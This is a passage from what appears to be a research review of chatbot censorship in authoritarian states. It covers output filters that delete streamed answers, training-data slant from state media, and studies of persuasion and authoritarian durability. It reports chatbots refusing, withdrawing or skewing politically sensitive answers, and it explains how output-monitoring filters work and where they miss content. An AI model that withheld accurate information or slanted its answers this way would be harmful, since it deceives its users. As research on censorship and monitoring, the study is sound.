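Audits have focused on China, and there is much less evidence about models made in other authoritarian states. Yadav and colleagues included prompts about Russia and tweets censored there, but no Russian model. The models they tested refused most often when a prompt was about China or Russia, which resembles the American pattern in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

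Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a test of Russian influence on models in general. The benchmark comes from the Estonian Language Institute, which the Estonian government sponsors, and ranks dozens of models by how well they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A model could presumably do well by refusing to discuss those topics at all, but the same refusal would count as censorship in Pan and Xu's test.

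Liu and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could ask a Russian chatbot, in both Russian and English, for help with a petition in Kazan and then with the same petition in Lyon. They would need to record refusals, redirections and hedged answers separately, because a test that counted only refusals would miss a chatbot that gave weaker help with the Kazan petition without refusing.

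## Measurements of the filters around the model

An audit records a chatbot's answer but usually can't show whether the model or the software around it withheld information. Providers that are legally responsible for every answer add a service filter because they can't rely on training alone to make the model censor consistently. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost the post of foreign minister, only one answer described the change as a normal rotation of officials. The other four cited the official report of Qin's dismissal and rumours of an affair.

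### From the prompt to the stock line

A service with a filter first checks the user's prompt. If it finds forbidden content, it sends back a stock line and the model never starts an answer. If the prompt passes, the service may search the web. The model then writes its answer token by token, and the service sends the text to the user's screen in pieces while the filter checks it. If the filter detects forbidden content, the service stops sending text, and the page replaces what it has already displayed with a stock line.

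Ablove and colleagues describe a user asking about mass surveillance in China. The service accepted the prompt, found pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and MIT Technology Review, and began an answer about cameras, a surveillance app in Xinjiang and arbitrary detention. Partway through, the answer failed the check, and the user's screen showed only a content security warning.

Text sometimes vanishes after users have seen it because many filters need the complete answer before they can judge it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company using such a filter can show the text immediately and risk having to withdraw it, or hold it back until the check is finished. Holding it back makes all users wait, including those with harmless requests.

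An answer that appears and then disappears is the most visible form of AI censorship, because users can see that the chatbot had answered. Those who read quickly may also have learned most of what the censor wanted to hide.

### Eighty questions, five services

Ablove and colleagues measured the filters of Baidu's chat service, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen from 9 to 16 March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to be sensitive, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They put every version to every service five times, each time in a new chat with web search available. A program typed the questions into each service's ordinary website at a human pace and saved what appeared on the screen. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the service to compare what the service sent with what a user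 would see.

The traffic showed whether a filter or the model itself had withheld an answer. When a model refuses, it gives the refusal as a complete answer, and the traffic looks normal. When a filter blocks something, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen send an error code, and Qwen's code also records whether the prompt or the answer triggered the block. Baidu and Doubao send no such code, so the researchers had to rely on indirect signs, such as a suggestion to change the subject in a chat where no answer had begun. The figures for these two services are therefore a little less certain.

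The table shows how many of the 240 question versions each service blocked at least once, and how often its blocks came at the output stage, after the model had begun to answer. Some of the percentages are calculated from other figures in the study.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share of blocks at the output stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% |
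| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% |
| Doubao | 14 | 11% |

All five companies are subject to the same rules, yet Baidu's filter blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao's. A filter has less to block if the company has trained its model to refuse or to give acceptable answers, and Liu and colleagues found that a Doubao model refused political requests very often. Doubao's low count therefore doesn't show that it is the most open service. The figures also don't show how often ordinary users encounter a filter, because the researchers chose questions that were likely to trigger one.

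If the prompt check in DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a prompt once, it generally did so all five times. All four blocked the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and of a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

Checks on the answer were much less consistent. Ablove and colleagues counted 349 questions that lost their answer at least once, but only 29 that lost it in all five tests. A model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain text that triggers the filter. The most reliable triggers were questions that are hard to answer without touching on a sensitive subject. Almost any correct answer to "Who is the leader of China?" includes Xi Jinping's name, and DeepSeek withdrew its answer at least four times out of five in every language. Baidu did the same when asked about tensions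 between China and the United States, where answers tend to mention territorial disputes in the South China Sea.

Web searches may also introduce forbidden material. When a prompt had passed the first check, DeepSeek delivered an answer 22 per cent of the time if it had searched the web and 88 per cent of the time if it hadn't. Kimi also delivered answers less often after searching, though the gap was smaller, while Qwen delivered them more often. DeepSeek searched fairly rarely, so it may have done so mainly for the kinds of questions it would have blocked anyway. The services' searches returned pages from sites that the Great Firewall blocks, including Wikipedia. When Wikipedia was among the results, DeepSeek blocked the answer 85 per cent of the time and Qwen 9 per cent.

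Blocked answers would have looked quite different to users across the five services. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen sometimes displayed text briefly before replacing it with an error message. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen withdrew were on average almost as long as complete ones, so the filter often took effect near the end. Doubao stopped mid-answer and added "Sorry, I can't answer your question". Baidu sent the whole answer to the browser but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two, which a user could easily mistake for a page that had failed to load.

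The stock lines also differ. DeepSeek's line describes the question as beyond its "current scope", Baidu's suggests a different topic, and Qwen's warns of "inappropriate content". None of them mentions the government or the law.

### Answers that vanished

Journalists and other researchers have also seen answers vanish in small tests. These tests can't show how common the problem is, but they show that it has lasted for nearly two years.

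In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app and website displayed text about the Tiananmen massacre and the repression of the Uyghurs, then deleted it. Smaller versions of the model run elsewhere gave censored answers far less consistently, which suggests that much of the censorship came from a filter on DeepSeek's own service.

In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, Li (2025) tested DeepSeek in Chinese and English that month for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Several English answers about Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang ran to more than 600 words and disappeared about two seconds after they were complete. In Chinese, DeepSeek mostly refused or repeated official slogans from the start, which left less for a filter to delete, so the most conspicuous censorship in this test was in English. Ablove and colleagues asked many more questions and found that DeepSeek's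 filter blocked almost as many in English (28 out of 80) as in simplified Chinese (30).

The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Qwen for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. Asked to list Chinese Nobel laureates, DeepSeek named several scientists, but its whole answer vanished as soon as it reached "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name. An answer comparing Xi Jinping's leadership style with Donald Trump's and Vladimir Putin's disappeared too. The filter seems to have reacted to a name mid-list, whereas in Deutsche Welle's test it acted after the answer was complete. DeepSeek may combine a quick check for particular words with a slower check of the whole text, or it may have changed its filter between the two tests.

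A test by China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, most closely resembles the invented case of the chemical plant. In August 2025, people in the city of Jiangyou protested against the official response to a violent school bullying case, and police beat some of them. Later that month, the group entered "Jiangyou police" into several chatbots. Kimi and Zhipu's GLM immediately declined to answer. DeepSeek began describing the protests, then deleted its whole answer. When the group asked Ernie about police beating people in Jiangyou, it displayed an apparently pre-written denial all at once instead of word by word.

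When a protest breaks out, a company can add the city's name to its filter in minutes, whereas no developer could have trained the model in advance to avoid the event. The company may need to do this if its chatbot can read the latest news online. Filters are therefore especially useful in an emergency, which is also when users are most likely to care that an answer has disappeared.

The most recent case comes from AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026). On the night of 17 November 2026, the group put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, four of them Chinese, in Spanish and in Chinese. In two cases, text appeared and then disappeared. One was DeepSeek's answer to a question in Spanish about whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek displayed its reasoning as it worked, including 29 search results and notes on five pages it had opened. The notes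 mentioned that the Cyberspace Administration of China lists the promotion of "extreme feminism" among the targets of its clean-up campaigns. The line about DeepSeek's current scope then replaced all of this. The filter had deleted accurate information about an official policy that the regulator itself had publicly announced.

### Conversations that ended or disappeared

Some services don't just block a single answer but end or erase the whole conversation, as Ernie Bot did in Pan and Xu's tests. Ablove and colleagues found a possible sign of how Baidu does this. In all 38 cases where Baidu's service stopped a question just before returning search results, it also sent a flag called "needClearHistory". The name suggests an instruction to delete the conversation, but doesn't prove that the flag does this.

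When Baidu opened Ernie to the public in 2023, it could also end a conversation without deleting it. Zhang (2023), in *How ERNIE, China's ChatGPT, Cracks Under Pressure*, found that the typing box disappeared when a conversation came close to a forbidden subject, and users had to start a new conversation. Zhang compared this with Microsoft's Bing Chat, an American product that did the same. The design has a practical reason whatever the subject, because a chatbot usually takes earlier messages into account when it writes a reply, so a sensitive topic can keep influencing its answers until the user starts again.

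Conversations can also disappear for reasons unrelated to filtering. The Next Web reported that when Alibaba closed Qwen's custom agents in July 2026, it warned users that they would lose their past conversations with the agents. Erasures that look like censorship seem to be rare, but a user whose conversation disappears also loses the evidence needed to report it.

### A warning or a by-product?

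A company might leave visible traces on purpose to remind users that a topic is off limits, or the traces might be an unwanted side effect of checking text after it has begun to appear.

Vanishing answers seem more likely to be a side effect of the filtering than a deliberate warning. A company that wanted to warn users could show a notice before the model wrote anything. Letting the answer appear first reveals some of the information that the censorship is meant to hide. The output checks are also inconsistent, so a user who loses an answer one day may get it the next. This makes them a poor way to teach people what is forbidden, which Roberts considered necessary for fear to work. DeepSeek's filter also deletes answers in English and Spanish, although the Chinese government gains little from intimidating users in Madrid.

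Other traces are harder to explain this way. Baidu sometimes left a complete answer on the screen but suggested talking about something else. Doubao did much the same when China Media Project asked about the bullying in Jiangyou. Since the answers stayed visible, these notices could only tell users that the topic was unwelcome. The companies may have added them for a more mundane reason, such as to be able to show the regulator that they had reacted.

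Qwen also displayed warnings next to complete answers, but these may have been a technical accident. The site normally suggests follow-up questions after an answer, and the traffic showed an error in the request for them. The filter had probably blocked these suggestions rather than the answer.

Improvements in filtering technology offer a way to test the two explanations. If companies don't want the traces, they will probably remove them once this becomes cheap enough. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that checks each token as the model produces it. The monitor that Li and colleagues built reads, on average, only the first 18 per cent of an answer and judges it about as well as filters that read the whole text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a filter that predicts whether an answer will become harmful before it is finished.

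An early check shortens the visible text but doesn't eliminate it. If a monitor needs 18 per cent of a 700-word answer, 126 words will already be on the screen. To hide the answer completely, the service would also have to delay the text until the monitor had checked it. The researchers tested these tools on harmful content in general, so the tools may work less well on Chinese politics, where a single name can make an answer unacceptable.

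DeepSeek's answers were still vanishing in November 2026, long after the company must have known about this. That is weak evidence that it wants users to notice, because it may have decided that a slower chatbot would be worse for it than an occasional embarrassing deletion, especially if the regulator doesn't object.

Comparing political answers with other forbidden ones would be more informative. Researchers could ask the same service about Tiananmen and about making a weapon, and record what appears on the screen each time. If both answers vanish in the same way, the service probably uses one general safety design. If only the political answer comes with a warning, the company more likely chose to display that warning.

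Researchers could also watch what a company does after it starts checking text before displaying it. A company that still showed users an explicit notice would at least be willing for them to know about the restriction, while one that replaced blocked answers with bland ones would probably prefer them not to notice. Researchers would have to examine the traffic again to tell these cases apart, because a service can hide text on the screen and still send it to the browser, as Baidu's did.

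## Experiments on training data and unnoticed slant

Examining network traffic can reveal a filter, but not a slant that a model picked up from its training text. This slant is the most covert form of chatbot censorship because even the developer may not know about it. It can also affect models from American companies that no Chinese regulator has inspected.

The fullest evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026). Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers couldn't trace a piece of propaganda from a newspaper into ChatGPT's answers. Instead they ran six studies, each covering part of that route.

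### From the newspaper to the model

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. They looked for long overlaps with about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. Among documents that mentioned leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

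*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the website Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in training data than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares copies of official text anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of both, official text was still 12 times as common.

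Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from other sites, which had presumably copied or quoted the official wording. A developer who excluded official websites would therefore still collect most of the matching documents.

Companies might remove such text before training, so the second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on it. The researchers gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of official writing. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the official phrases were less predictable than the common ones, so the repetitiveness of official prose probably does not explain the result.

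Only the third study changed a model's training and observed the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13b, a small model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained it further on up to 64,000 documents. One version was trained on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. An AI judge then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of the original model.

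After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the government nearly 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text both answered that it is. The version trained on all 64,000 scripted articles answered that "China is a democratic country". The effect also spread to other languages, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

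This experiment shows that state media can slant a model, but not how much it has slanted any model that people use. Llama was trained on the official text last, and later text tends to influence a model more, whereas a commercial model is trained on the same text mixed with vast amounts of other writing. The experiment also tested only the effect of a state adding text. Waight and colleagues did not train a model on Chinese web text with the censored posts restored, so the effect of deletion remains unmeasured.

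### The same question in two languages

A model's answer tends to draw most heavily on training text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media had influenced commercial models, their answers about China should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into the same language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce.

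The researchers then used AI judges to test more models. The Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8 per cent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. These figures measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100 per cent.

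The gap also appeared in the fifth study, which used real people's questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, taken from logs of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests from the logs, half were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or a work document, while 30 per cent were for information or an opinion. Any slant may therefore reach people who never used the chatbot, through essays and documents that carry the user's name.

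The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. In these countries, one government's media policy can affect much of what exists online in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable to its leaders and institutions than the English answer. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

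Any tendency for people to write more kindly about their own country in their own language should apply in Norway as much as in Turkmenistan, so it doesn't easily explain the link with press freedom. But countries without a free press also differ from others in many other ways, including how much people there write online. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

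### Newer models

The paper's audits used answers that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude 3 models gave between November 2023 and February 2025. The companies had largely retired these models by the time the paper appeared, so Messing (2026), one of the co-authors, built a website that repeats the main tests on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a very strong negative correlation (−0.89) with favourable answers in the local language.

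The paper passed refusals to the judge, and they usually lost to the fuller answer in the other language. The website's *Model Audit* page, which compares answers in Chinese and English, leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. This measures covert censorship better because it separates slant from refusal, but it discards a lot of data. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 per cent of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5 per cent. The website also replaced the paper's single AI judge with a panel of six, although two of the models in *Cross-National Audit* still had only one judge.

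Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that appears in both, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy". When Messing compared the models with one another in the same language, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

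Newer models also completed more of the official phrases from memory. Part of that rise may come from the method described in *Memorization Evidence*. The new models could write up to four times as much text as the old ones, and the test now looks for a match anywhere in it.

### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in many ways besides censorship. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt reduced this problem by comparing simplified with traditional Chinese. A sentence has the same words and grammar in both scripts, but a model's training text in each script comes from different places. Most simplified text comes from mainland China, and much of the traditional text comes from Taiwan and Hong Kong, where people can write more freely.

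Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers tested seven American models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Gemini 1.5 models, two Claude 3.5 models and Llama 3.2. Each prompt asked the model to "tell me about" a subject. The subjects included 582 keywords that trigger censorship in China, 500 political prisoners, 65 other sensitive topics and, for comparison, 491 ordinary nouns. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each script. The contrasting answers about the Uyghurs came from this line of research.

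Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship in all seven models, but the pattern depends on the measure. One measure was a classifier trained to distinguish Baidu's censored encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia, which correctly sorted 91 per cent of a separate set of news articles. For GPT-4o, Llama and both Gemini models, it flagged significantly more answers as censored in simplified characters than in traditional ones. For the two Claude models, it flagged almost no answers in simplified characters but many in traditional ones. On a second measure, how opinionated the answers were, four models, including GPT-4o, were significantly less opinionated in simplified characters.

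Some of these results are less convincing because answers about the ordinary nouns also differed between scripts. This happened with Llama on the first measure and with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the second. Without those cases, three models show a difference only on the first measure and two only on the second.

Ahmed and colleagues also counted a significant difference in refusals as possible evidence, whichever script had more. As a group, the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times, compared with 7,850 in simplified), which is hard to attribute to mainland censorship. The study is good evidence that the script affects the answer, but weaker evidence that censored training text is the reason in every model.

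Two later studies also found that script matters. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek's model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions and labelled fairly few of either model's answers as Chinese propaganda. The rates for OpenAI's model were 4.8 per cent in simplified characters and 1.6 per cent in traditional ones. DeepSeek's were higher, at 6.8 and 2.4 per cent, but both models' rates were about three times as high in simplified characters as in traditional ones.

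*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) found a much larger gap in a compressed model from the American company Nvidia. Asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.91 in simplified characters, 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced no such gap. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the question, but others can repeat the test because the model is free to download.

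Ko also searched 740,000 web documents and found that simplified Chinese text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional Chinese text did. This fits the idea that the model learned the difference from the web. But Nvidia also trained it on material generated by Chinese companies' models, and the published information doesn't show which source was responsible.

### A slant that nobody ordered

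A government can influence models this way without having chatbots in mind. Chinese officials script news and delete posts to control what people in China read, and AI companies then collect what remains online. Waight and colleagues think the influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. In the Good Authority article, they report no evidence that governments have tried to steer models this way, though they expect some to try.

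State media also have an advantage because they are free to read, while many independent newspapers charge. The same imbalance affects chatbots that search the web. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American advocacy think tank FDD, reports that most major traditional news sites block AI companies' crawlers, so chatbots often send users to state media. Users can at least see where a claim came from when a chatbot links to its source, but they can't tell from an answer which training text influenced it.

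This kind of slant also can't work as a display of power, because its source is hidden. As a check on their first study, Waight and colleagues searched the training data for transcripts of Xinwen Lianbo, the evening news programme that Huang used to explain propaganda as a signal of strength. They found a similar pattern of overlap, which was greater on political subjects. Viewers of the programme know that it comes from the state, but a chatbot that has learned from the transcripts answers under its own name. Users who don't notice the slant can't conclude from it that the state is strong, and those who do notice have little reason to suspect Beijing if the chatbot is American.

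However, the content might be more persuasive when readers can't tell where it came from. Huang's participants knew they were seeing crude propaganda, and they thought less of the regime afterward. The same claims might be more convincing in ChatGPT's even tone, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Do people's opinions follow?

The studies of training data measure models' answers, not their effect on readers. The best available evidence on that effect comes from persuasion experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had adults in Britain talk to chatbots that tried to persuade them on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions more than a 200-word message did. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

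But these chatbots openly argued for a position, while a slanted answer looks like plain information. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments that are a closer match. The 2,582 participants wrote about a social issue with an AI tool that suggested ways to finish their sentences that favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

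Participants' stated opinions moved towards the tool's position, and most noticed neither the bias nor its influence. The effect was weaker when people only read the suggestions as ordinary text, so putting biased words into one's own writing seems to matter. This is relevant to the ChatGPT logs, where half of the political requests were for help writing a text. But someone who has ChatGPT write a whole essay may think about it less than someone who accepts half a sentence at a time, and might absorb less of its position.

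### When users know

If slant works because people don't notice it, warning them should weaken it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand tested this in experiments with 3,208 Americans, on housing policy and other political questions. The general warning was that AI systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue.

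The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (plausible range 37 to 60). Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no clear further difference, so they didn't need to know the slant to resist it. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's overall trust in AI.

This gives a regime that relies on slant a reason to hide even the general fact that it slants answers. Open refusals don't share this weakness, since they withhold the answer even from someone who knows it is being censored.

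Other experiments suggest that awareness doesn't always help. Warnings given before or after the task made no difference to people who used the biased writing tool. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". People who expect a chatbot to argue with them can look for flaws in its case, but a suggested phrase offers no argument to reject. A slanted answer that leaves out an important fact may be more like the phrase, because a warning about bias doesn't tell the reader which fact is missing.

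The content of the warning matters too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans to give up a view that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. A mild notice had no effect when it said that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. Telling people that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed reduced persuasion by 23 per cent, or by 28 per cent with details about the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive. People who read the stronger version wrote more and argued back more.

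ChatGPT was instructed to be truthful in this experiment, so the warning also made people less receptive to accurate corrections. A government could exploit this by telling its citizens that foreign chatbots are hostile to their country. Citizens who managed to reach one might then discount an accurate answer about a censored event.

Knowing where a chatbot comes from seems to do little to make people harder to persuade. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 Americans debate a chatbot labeled either American or Chinese. The chatbot was GPT-4o in both cases. The Chinese label made people trust the chatbot's intentions less before the debate, but it changed their minds just as much. The topics were government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid. Neither was about China, so participants had no obvious reason to think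 a Chinese company would want to mislead them. The label might have mattered more in debates about Taiwan or Tiananmen.

These results are compatible if people resist only when they suspect a motive to mislead them, not whenever they know a system is imperfect or foreign. The filing number on a Chinese app therefore probably does little to make users wary, and a standard notice about the limits of AI would resemble the mild warning that had no effect on Americans.

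### What experiments in democracies can't settle

All of these participants lived in the United States or Britain, where researchers can freely warn people about a chatbot and offer them a balanced account afterwards. Users in China may get no such warning, because a company has little reason to tell customers that its answers favour the government, and a critic who says so publicly may be censored. Many Chinese users may have worked it out for themselves, though no one knows how many, and a warning would add less for them than it did for Americans.

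The experiments also measure the wrong outcome for many state-aligned answers. Their chatbots usually argued against what participants already believed, and the researchers recorded how far opinions moved. But someone who grew up with Chinese state media may get much the same account from a chatbot as from a schoolbook. If the answer reinforces what that person already believes, their opinion doesn't change, and a before-and-after comparison shows no effect. A better test would compare people who got the slanted answer with people who got a full one. Chen and Yang's experiment with foreign news came close to this, and the full account did change what students thought of the government.

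Chinese speakers abroad would be easier to study. Ahmed and colleagues expect many of them to use Western chatbots in Chinese, which would expose them to some of the censorship that they or their families left behind. Researchers could vary the script of the answers or add a warning, then measure opinions with little risk to anyone. But a warning may be useful precisely because people abroad can check an answer against other sources.

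An American who stops believing a chatbot about housing policy can find another source in seconds. A user in China who has been warned about a chatbot's slant but has no VPN may doubt its account of a protest at a chemical plant and still have no way to learn what happened. That user is harder to persuade but no better informed, and may end up believing nothing about the protest, which a regime that mainly wants people to stay at home could probably accept.

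## Does AI censorship make authoritarian rule more durable?

Nobody has yet measured whether censored chatbots help a regime stay in power. China's rules for them date only from 2023, and entrenchment, a lasting rise in a regime's ability to survive, takes years to observe. Talgatova finds that researchers don't definitively understand how even older methods of information control affect long-term stability. The closest measurements concern facial recognition, and most other work is theory and prediction.

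### Two routes to entrenchment

One way AI censorship can make authoritarian rule more durable is through chatbots replacing other sources of information. People who take every question to a chatbot spend less time with newspapers, search results and gossip, where they used to come across things they hadn't thought to ask about. Someone who has never heard of a protest at a chemical plant won't ask about it. In an interview with Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Roberts compared today's few dominant models with television before cable, when a handful of channels supplied most people's information and were easy to co-opt. Roberts wasn't sure how long this concentration would last.

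The other route is resignation, in which users know what the chatbot won't discuss and stop asking, although they may still want to know. This requires censorship to be overt at least at first, because people have to find out where the limits are.

In normal times the two routes look the same from outside, since the company's logs contain few questions about protests either way. The difference should appear if the plant catches fire. Users on the displacement route would probably believe a false reassurance about the smoke, but those who later fell ill might stop trusting the chatbot about everything else. Resigned users would ask their neighbours or check a foreign website instead. They have less reason to feel cheated, but they kept quiet without believing the government. Their silence could end quickly once they see other people speaking openly, because each of them learns that the others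 had not believed it either.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) makes a similar point about surveillance, using the economist Timur Kuran's term "preference falsification" for feigning loyalty while holding grievances. It also describes the November 2022 protests against China's Covid restrictions, where demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. Onlookers can understand a blank sheet as a slogan only if they already know what the holder isn't allowed to write, so these crowds seem more resigned than ignorant.

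The routes would also have different effects if an uncensored chatbot became free and easy to reach. Under displacement, most people would ignore its political answers at first, as the students in Chen and Yang's study ignored foreign news, but those who got into the habit of reading them might change their minds a good deal. Resigned users would try it at once but learn less, because they already suspected much of what it told them. Any real population contains both kinds of people, and a survey could estimate the mix by asking users to guess which questions a chatbot refuses, since only resigned users should guess well.

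### Facial recognition and later protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI strengthens an authoritarian government. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. About 28,000 of these were between security agencies, such as local police, and facial-recognition companies.

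Unrest led local security agencies in China to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit below the province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, agencies there bought about 0.20 standard deviations more of the technology in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, the researchers looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. This gave a larger estimate, 0.35 to 0.38, but the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

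It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because places with more unrest buy more AI. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually brings protesters out, and found that it had less effect where the police already owned more of the technology. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

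The estimate of a quarter is rough, with a standard error that implies a plausible range from almost nothing to about half. The technology was also not assigned at random, and modern, well-run places might simply have fewer protests. AI contracts with hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect on unrest, which counts against that explanation. Places with more AI may also keep more protests out of the news. The researchers reply that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which should attract censors to different degrees.

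The companies also gained. Within two years of a first security contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues argue that this could become a cycle in which unrest leads to contracts that improve AI, and better AI suppresses unrest. They don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI "yet".

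The study is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because facial recognition helps the police find people who have already gone out to protest, while a chatbot can only withhold information or help. The study also counts incidents, which are a poor guide to a regime's durability, since a regime can survive many protests or fall to one. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite this technology. The two findings are compatible, since AI may prevent some protests while grievances produce even more.

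### Predictions of lasting autocracy

The strongest claims about durability concern AI that is much more capable than a censored chatbot. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to do anything a person can do through a computer. In a passage that Truex quotes, Amodei argues that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, that there are limits to how inhumane those people will be, and that a regime using AI instead would not face those limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the tools Amodei has in mind: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, strategic advice, and propaganda tailored to one person over years.

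Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) starts from a similar premise. It argues that one person or a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, if AI outperformed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Machines that obeyed the coup's leaders would then replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires.

Both arguments depend on AI that can do the work of a security force and that obeys the ruler. An October 2026 article disputes whether surveillance gives a ruler this power to enforce. Jie (Jason) Lian of the *Journal of Democracy* summarises its argument as "seeing is not enforcing", because a regime's henchmen can still shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good objection as long as regimes need henchmen, but it no longer applies if Amodei is right that machines could replace them.

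Of these predictions, the one about tailored propaganda applies most directly to chatbots. Roberts told Truex that studies of targeted messages haven't found large effects, though even a small effect could matter if it reached a few important people. In the same interview, Pan doubted that the results of persuasion experiments would carry over to real life, where many sources compete for attention. But this reason for doubt is weakest if displacement has left the other sources without an audience.

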